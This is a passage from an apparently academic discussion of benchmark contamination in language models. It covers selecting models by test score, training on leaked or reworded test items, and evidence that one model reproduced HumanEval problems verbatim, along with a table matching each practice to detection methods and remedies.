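Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. On this view, choosing a learning rate by its test score and memorizing the answers are two ends of one scale. The mixed practices seem to support this, because a developer can move gradually from general exercises to test-like exercises, then to paraphrases and finally to copies, without crossing an obvious line. The information-theoretic limits also apply however test information reaches the model, provided that we count every bit of it.

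Matton and colleagues also define "contamination" broadly, as any procedure that exposes a model to the test before evaluation, including choosing between versions of the model by their test scores. But they discuss direct leaks, model-written exercises and overfitting during selection separately, because each leaves different evidence.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) also combines the two views. It places ordinary benchmarking, "benchmaxxing" (optimising for a benchmark without using its test items) and "benchleaking" (training on the items themselves) on a scale of increasing exposure. But it uses different evidence for each, and the evidence for benchmaxxing is a high score that falls on altered or new tasks. For example, two coding models lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when familiar tasks were changed slightly. Such a fall could also mean the changes made the tasks harder.

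The evidence for benchleaking is that a model writes out an exact copy of a test item that was not in its prompt. Researchers gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, and let each model continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval with their official solutions. Choosing between model versions by score could not produce that text. As with other tests for memorized text, a low count would not rule out leakage.

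The researchers then recalculated each score with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is too severe as an estimate of ability because it gives the model no credit for reproduced problems it could have solved without memorizing them. For example, it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%.

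The case for separate categories is strongest when it comes to deciding what to check and what to change:

| Practice | Evidence that can reveal it | What can reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing model versions by score | Lower scores on reserved items from the same source | More test items and less detailed feedback |
| Training on exact copies | Matches in the training data, or items the model can reproduce | Removing copies before training |
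| Training on reworded items | A search by meaning; new items may reveal only part of the gain | Removing paraphrases, and testing the ability in another way |
| Training on the test task | A changed question format, or a different test of the same ability | Giving every model the same practice |
| Choosing training data by score | Retraining after removing matches | Cleaning every candidate dataset before comparing scores |

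Except for pure practice on the test task, all these methods can make a model depend on particular test items, and the damage can grow with the amount of information about those items that influences the model. Mathematically, these methods differ only in degree, but ranking them by degree gives little help in choosing a remedy. Training on the test task does not fit well in such a ranking, because a model can gain 20 points from practice without any information about particular test items and keep the whole gain on new items.

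When a practice combines leakage and reuse, the order of the remedies matters. If a developer chooses a filter by its benchmark score and only then deletes the leaked pages, the final model's training data may be free of leaked text, but the leak will already have influenced the choice of filter.
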